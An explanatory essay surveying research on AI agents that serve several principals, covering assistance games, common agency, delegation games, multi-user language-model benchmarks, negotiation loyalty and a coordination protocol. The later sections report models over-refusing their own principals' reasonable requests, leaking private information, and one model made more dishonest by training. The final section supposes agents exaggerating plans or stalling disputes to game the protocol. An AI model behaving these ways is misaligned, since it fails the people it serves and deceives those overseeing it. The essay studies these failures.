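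A caring supervisor might reasonably refuse to run the cake bet. Ana and Ben expect a combined 54, but they will get 30 whatever the cake's colour, and sharing would give them 40. They gain only by their own estimates, which can't both be right. The supervisor would also be tempted to call off the bet once the cake arrived, since an even split would then give a higher total. Critch and Russell's plan therefore requires the supervisor to commit to the bet, much as a parent might commit to not rescuing a child who overspends.

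Critch and Russell still see a practical benefit in such plans. Two countries that can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave may each build their own and race to finish first, leaving less time to make either system safe. A system that lets each side bet on its own beliefs may be easier to share. But Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they don't act again after creating the system.

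### Several principals paying one agent

Principals can also share an agent without agreeing on any W, because each can offer to pay the agent for what they want. The economists Bernheim and Whinston analysed this arrangement in 1986 and called it common agency. Suppose an agent who cares only about money can do one of three jobs for Ana and Ben.

| Job | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
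| Ana's favourite | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| compromise | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Say Ana offers 5 for her favourite and 2 for the compromise, while Ben offers 5 for his favourite and 3 for the compromise. The agent earns 5 from any of the jobs, so it is willing to do the compromise, which leaves Ana with 3 and Ben with 2. Neither can do better by changing their offers. If Ana offered less for the compromise, for instance, the agent would do Ben's favourite job and she would get nothing.

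These offers are "truthful" in Bernheim and Whinston's sense. Ana values her favourite job 3 more than the compromise and offers 3 more for it, and Ben's offers differ by 2 for the same reason. Bernheim and Whinston showed that equilibria with truthful offers maximise the total. But there are other equilibria. If Ana and Ben each offer 7 for their own favourite and nothing for the compromise, the agent may do Ana's job, for a total of 8. Neither can alone get the agent to choose the compromise, because they would have to pay at least 7 for it and it is worth only 5 to each of them.

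Common agency is less efficient when the principals can't see what the agent does. Bernheim and Whinston found that competing principals then get the efficient action only if they could have got it by acting together, without paying more than they would if they could see what the agent did.

### When people act first and a robot responds

A supervisor that can't use money may try to learn what people want by watching them. In an assistance game, a robot acts on behalf of a person whose payoffs it doesn't know at first. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to a robot that serves several people. The people act first, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

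The order of moves is the same as in Becker's family, where the head acted last and so could reward good behaviour. But the head of the family could see everyone's income and make up any losses with money. The robot has to infer what people want from their actions, and it has no money to give, so each person has a reason to mislead it.

Suppose Ana likes a room at 20 degrees and Ben likes 24. Each heats their own room for some days while a robot watches, and the robot then heats a room they share for one day. Each day, a person loses the square of the gap between the room's temperature and their ideal. If the robot assumes each person's setting is their ideal, it minimises their total loss by choosing the average. If both set their rooms honestly, the robot chooses 22 degrees and each person loses 4 in the shared room. If Ana sets her own room to 16, the robot chooses 20, which is her ideal.

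If Ana and Ben care only about the shared room, each will keep exaggerating more in response to the other until both reach the limits of the dial. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, the shared room ends up at 20 degrees. The dial's limits are the only reason that Ben loses 16 and Ana loses nothing.

The exaggeration costs Ana something if she has to live in the cold room. Let β be how much her days there matter compared with the day in the shared room. If Ben is honest, her best setting is

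20 − 4/(4β + 1).

This is 16 degrees if β is zero, 19.2 if it is 1 and 19.9 if it is 10. She never becomes completely honest, because a tiny exaggeration does her almost no harm. A dial with only whole degrees solves this. If β is 7, each of them then does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give the general condition. Honesty is always best if β is greater than M/γ, where M is the most anyone could gain from the robot's response and γ is the least anyone loses by acting against their own preferences. They call such arrangements "collegial" because people earn enough of their reward through their own work.

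Without such a cost, the problem is hard to avoid. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Gibbard, which implies that if nobody can ever gain by misleading the robot, it must choose between only two outcomes, let one person dictate the result, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. They also show that, for one common way of learning from demonstrations, a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading behaviour.

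A real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from the messages people sent it, and pranksters, who faced no penalty for sending extreme messages, taught it to make racist comments in less than a day.

Even a modest loss from misrepresenting a preference helps discourage people from doing it. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who each choose one of three options. A robot then picks the most popular option, breaking ties at random. Suppose Ana gets 46 from soup, 42 from curry and 12 from stew, while Ben cooks curry and Cleo cooks stew. If Ana cooks soup, the robot picks one of the three dishes at random, which is worth 33.3 to her on average. If she cooks curry, the robot cooks curry, which is worth 42 to her, so she gets more from the robot's choice by cooking curry even though she prefers soup.

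If people don't care about the meals they cook themselves, a third of all possible preferences would give someone a reason to mislead in some situation like this one. The share falls to a ninth if their own meal matters as much as the robot's, and to about 1.6 per cent if it matters ten times as much. In general, the share is 1/(3 + 6β), where β is how much their own meal matters relative to the robot's. Ana would still mislead if the meals mattered equally, because two curries are worth 84 to her and a soup followed by a random dish is worth only 79.3, but she would choose soup if she had to cook for three days first.

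Even when people behave honestly, their behaviour may not reveal enough for the robot to choose well. Suppose two people value soup at 51 and curry at 49, and a third values curry at 100 and soup at 0. A robot that sees only their favourite dishes will cook soup, for a total of 102, although curry would give 198. The first of the two papers proves that when a robot learns only people's favourites, its losses can keep growing in proportion to the time it operates, whereas with a single person it would lose nothing. The paper therefore proposes a method that gives people a reason to reveal their full ranking of the options.

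### One agent for each principal

Principals who don't trust a shared supervisor can each delegate to their own agent. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study what the principals get when these agents interact, and measure four things.

| | An agent and its principal | The agents as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | how closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | how closely the agents' preferences match one another |
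| Capability | how much of its attainable payoff the agent gets, given what the others do | how far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium |

In the main example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for using the motorway alone and 2 for using the beach road alone. If both take the motorway, congestion cuts the payoff to 3 each, and if both take the beach road, they get nothing. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 6 in total instead of the 8 they would get by splitting up. Each car might be serving its own passenger perfectly. If one passenger would prefer the beach road, that passenger's car also has an individual alignment problem.

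Sourbut and colleagues show that principals can end up with almost none of what they could have had, even when each agent is perfectly controlled. This can happen in a prisoner's dilemma with extreme payoffs, where each agent gets 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 101 and the other gets 0. Two capable agents, each loyal to its own principal, will both defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 100.

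Agents whose preferences almost match can fail just as badly. Suppose two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both get the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they nearly agree about which outcomes are good. But each does best by naming one less than the other whenever it can, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

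Small mistakes can also add up. Suppose two agents can each make up to 1,000 parts, and a customer pays each agent for its own parts, up to one more than the other agent makes. Fully capable agents will both make 1,000. Agents that settle for 90 per cent of what they could get may stop at nine parts each, since neither could be paid for more than 10 while the other makes nine.

Even agents with perfect scores for control and capability may not achieve the highest total payoff for their principals, because of Harsanyi's problem of scale. Suppose one outcome is worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and another is worth 5 to Ben and nothing to Ana. If Ana's agent multiplies her payoffs by 10, it still ranks every gamble as she does. But agents that maximise the sum of their own numbers will choose Ana's outcome, because they count it as 10 and Ben's as 5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such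 agents always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome for their principals, but are guaranteed to reach the highest total only if every agent multiplies its principal's payoffs by the same factor.

When the scales do match, they can bound how far the principals' average payoff falls below the best:

shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)].

IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i with its principal, and mᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences. K is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences, n is the number of principals, and r converts the agents' units into the principals'. CC is the agents' capability as a group. w\* is the agents' best possible average, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst average they might settle for given their individual mistakes. The first term accounts for disloyalty, w₀ − w_ε for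 incompetence, and the last term for agents that don't work well together. Alignment between the agents appears in a separate bound, which limits the gap between the best available outcome and one in which everybody gets their favourite.

In tests on small random games, the principals' payoffs rose with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also found alignment much easier than capability to estimate from data. To judge a capability, an observer has to know how well the agents could have done, and agents that always play the same way may never reveal this.

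### How language models handle several users

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several people at once. Developers mostly train chat models on conversations with one user, so the models received everyone's messages as a single user's text, with labels showing who had written each message.

In one task, people sent conflicting requests, and the model had to decide which to follow and then carry those out. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks for help continuing it. In another, the model guarded confidential records and had to help authorised users while refusing others, some of whom lied about their authority. In the last, it had to arrange a meeting among people who revealed their availability gradually. The table gives scores out of 100 for the four models from different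 developers with the highest averages, and for the weakest model.

| Model | Chooses the right requests | Carries them out | Protects private information | Helps authorised users | Arranges the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
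| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly every model was worse at carrying out instructions when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent with compatible requests to 86.8 per cent with conflicting ones. Privacy also tended to weaken over a long conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a single-question test would have made it look safer than it was.

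These scores measure how well the models follow rules about whom to obey, not how well they combine people's goals. Yang and colleagues fixed W in advance, putting the more senior person's request first when requests conflicted and counting everyone equally in the meeting task. A model could score perfectly without having to judge whether a junior employee's serious problem should outweigh a manager's minor preference. Yang and colleagues warn that a real assistant that simply obeyed seniority could strengthen existing inequalities of power.

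### Loyalty to one side

An agent that negotiates for one person has to resist the person it is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in this position. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents for such disputes. In one example, the agent is asking $15,000 for a car, and its principal has privately told it that she would accept $12,000 but nothing below $11,500. A disloyal agent might tell the buyer her minimum, give in to an ultimatum or mention that she is eager to sell. An agent can also fail by refusing its own principal's reasonable requests.

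The main test used 36 situations, each with three different sets of instructions, and repeated them five times. Another language model played the other party. Nine models failed in 5.5 to 19.5 per cent of cases, GLM-4.6 in 46 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 54 per cent, GPT-5 in 71 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 per cent. The three worst models hardly ever leaked anything and failed mostly by refusing to help their principals. Li and Shi didn't test the same models with only one person present, so these models may refuse too much in general.

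Telling models to treat the other party as an untrustworthy stranger helped some of them, cutting Qwen3-32B's failures from 25 to 12 per cent in one set of runs. It didn't help the three worst models, which tended to refuse even more. It could also make an agent mistake its own principal for the stranger. In 12 situations designed to test this, the agent wrongly refused its principal nine times. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to three.

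Li and Shi argue that there is a structural trade-off between leaking information and refusing too much. None of their prompts or training methods achieved low rates of both, and further training of small models improved one at the expense of the other. But a better method may still exist. In Yang and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 scored above 90 for both privacy and helpfulness. That test put less emphasis on bargaining, so it doesn't refute Li and Shi, but it suggests that the trade-off is less severe in some settings.

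Loyalty can also conflict with honesty. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi cite, training Opus 4.7 to do business and resist hostile agents unintentionally made it more dishonest. Anthropic removed that training from Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

### When no one has authority over all the agents

Loyal agents still need a way to settle conflicts between their principals. An orchestrator can decide for a team that serves one client, but two engineers' coding agents may edit the same files when neither engineer has authority over both agents. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for such cases, with rules and message formats that agents from different owners can share.

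Under the protocol, an agent announces what it plans to change before it starts. A program called the coordinator compares these plans and reports any overlap. The agents can then negotiate and, if that fails, pass the dispute to an arbiter the participants have agreed on, usually a person. If nobody settles it in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to whatever is in dispute. The protocol also records who decided what, so each principal can check afterwards.

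In one demonstration, an agent working on security and another tidying up code both planned to change the same two files. Each concluded separately that the security fix should go first, and the tidying agent then redid its work on the corrected files. In another demonstration, agents for a father, mother and child planned a holiday. The father's agent wanted two nights of camping and the mother's wanted a hotel for one of them, so they agreed on one night of each.

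Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing connected pieces of code. The review took 131.8 seconds when the agents worked one after another with a person mediating, and 27.4 seconds under the protocol. The agents spent about the same time thinking in both cases, but waiting and rework fell from 68.7 seconds to 3.0. This was a single run, and much of the gain came from letting the agents work at the same time, which another system might also have allowed.

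The protocol determines who may decide, but it doesn't provide a W for them to use. It also leaves room for strategic behaviour. An agent could announce a much larger plan than it needs so that it has something to give up in negotiation, just as Ana could exaggerate to the robot without penalty. An agent whose principal likes things as they are could let a dispute run past the deadline, since the coordinator would then block the change. Qian and colleagues assume an honest coordinator and leave a full analysis of lying agents to later work.
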